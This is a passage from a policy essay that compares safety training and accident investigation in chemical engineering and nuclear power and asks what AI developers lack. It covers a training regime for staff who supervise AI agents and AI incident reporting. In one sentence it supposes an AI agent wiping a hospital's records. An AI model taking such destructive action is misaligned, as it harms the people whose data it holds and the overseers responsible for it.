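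| What failure costs | A department could lose accreditation; a chemical company loses nothing | Probation or lost accreditation, and closer attention from a regulator that can shut the plant |
| Evidence of effect | More courses, and longer ones | Accredited training at every plant; better performance with many possible causes |

ABET's rule puts pressure only on the department, which is not involved when an engineer later has to choose between a hazard study and a delivery date. The nuclear system puts pressure on the company where that choice is made. It also gives the company a reason to keep training people as equipment changes, whereas a graduate's last lesson in process safety might be thirty years old.

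Neither industry had a control group. Nearly all US engineering degrees are accredited, so the hazards criterion applied to almost every chemical engineering department at once, and all the nuclear companies joined INPO's program. A study could still have compared how performance changed at plants accredited early and late. Duke Power's Oconee plant had five programs accredited in August 1983, while many other plants waited until the second half of the decade. Better-run plants probably applied first, though, which would have exaggerated the benefit. A study could also have compared departments, which had their first reviews under the hazards criterion in different years between 2012 and 2018. But a department could have changed its courses well before its review, as many engineering programs seem to have done in the 1990s.

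### Which of these conditions AI developers have

AI has few of the conditions that helped in these two cases. Chemical engineers had two decades of teaching materials, and nuclear companies could describe in detail what a competent electrician or operator does. Developers are only beginning to agree on what someone who tests or supervises an AI agent should be able to do.

The five-step nuclear method could still work for a narrow job. A hospital could analyze what its IT staff do when they connect an agent to patient records, and conclude that they must be able to set its permissions, read its logs and shut it off. It could train them on a copy of the system and plant a fault to see who notices. When the vendor releases a new version, the hospital would repeat the analysis. This requires an employer willing to pay for it, but no accreditor or new degree.

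Nuclear companies accepted INPO's accreditation of their training partly because their licenses depended on the NRC. They also feared that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. AI developers need no comparable federal license to operate. The largest ones share a weaker common interest in safety, and in 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work together on it, but the forum does not accredit training. An industry program like INPO's could suit these few companies because they employ the people who test the most capable models. It would be much less suitable for the many thousands of businesses that only use those models, where ABET's approach of teaching future employees may reach more workers.

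AI's most obvious gap is the lack of a body like the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The CSB cannot fine anyone or write rules, but it can demand documents, test a company's recipe in a laboratory, send recommendations to whoever it thinks should act, and publicly track whether they do. No federal agency has that job for AI accidents in general. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate when an AI system is driving, but it would have no role if an AI agent wiped a hospital's records. After investigating the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, the NTSB sent recommendations to federal and state officials and to Uber, but none to universities.

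States have started to collect reports of AI safety incidents. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, which must publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027. The summaries could give instructors some material, but the office does not have to find out why an incident happened, and the cases that students remember depend on that kind of detail.

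Congress could assign investigations to a new board or an existing agency. Either would need access to a developer's logs and the freedom to criticize regulators as well as companies. It would also need lasting political support, which the CSB has not always had. The White House proposed closing the CSB in 2025. To blame an accident on a gap in education, investigators would also need evidence of the gap. The CSB could cite a survey of 180 departments. Someone investigating an AI accident today would find no equivalent, because even the best recent count of AI degrees does not record which ones require any teaching about safety.
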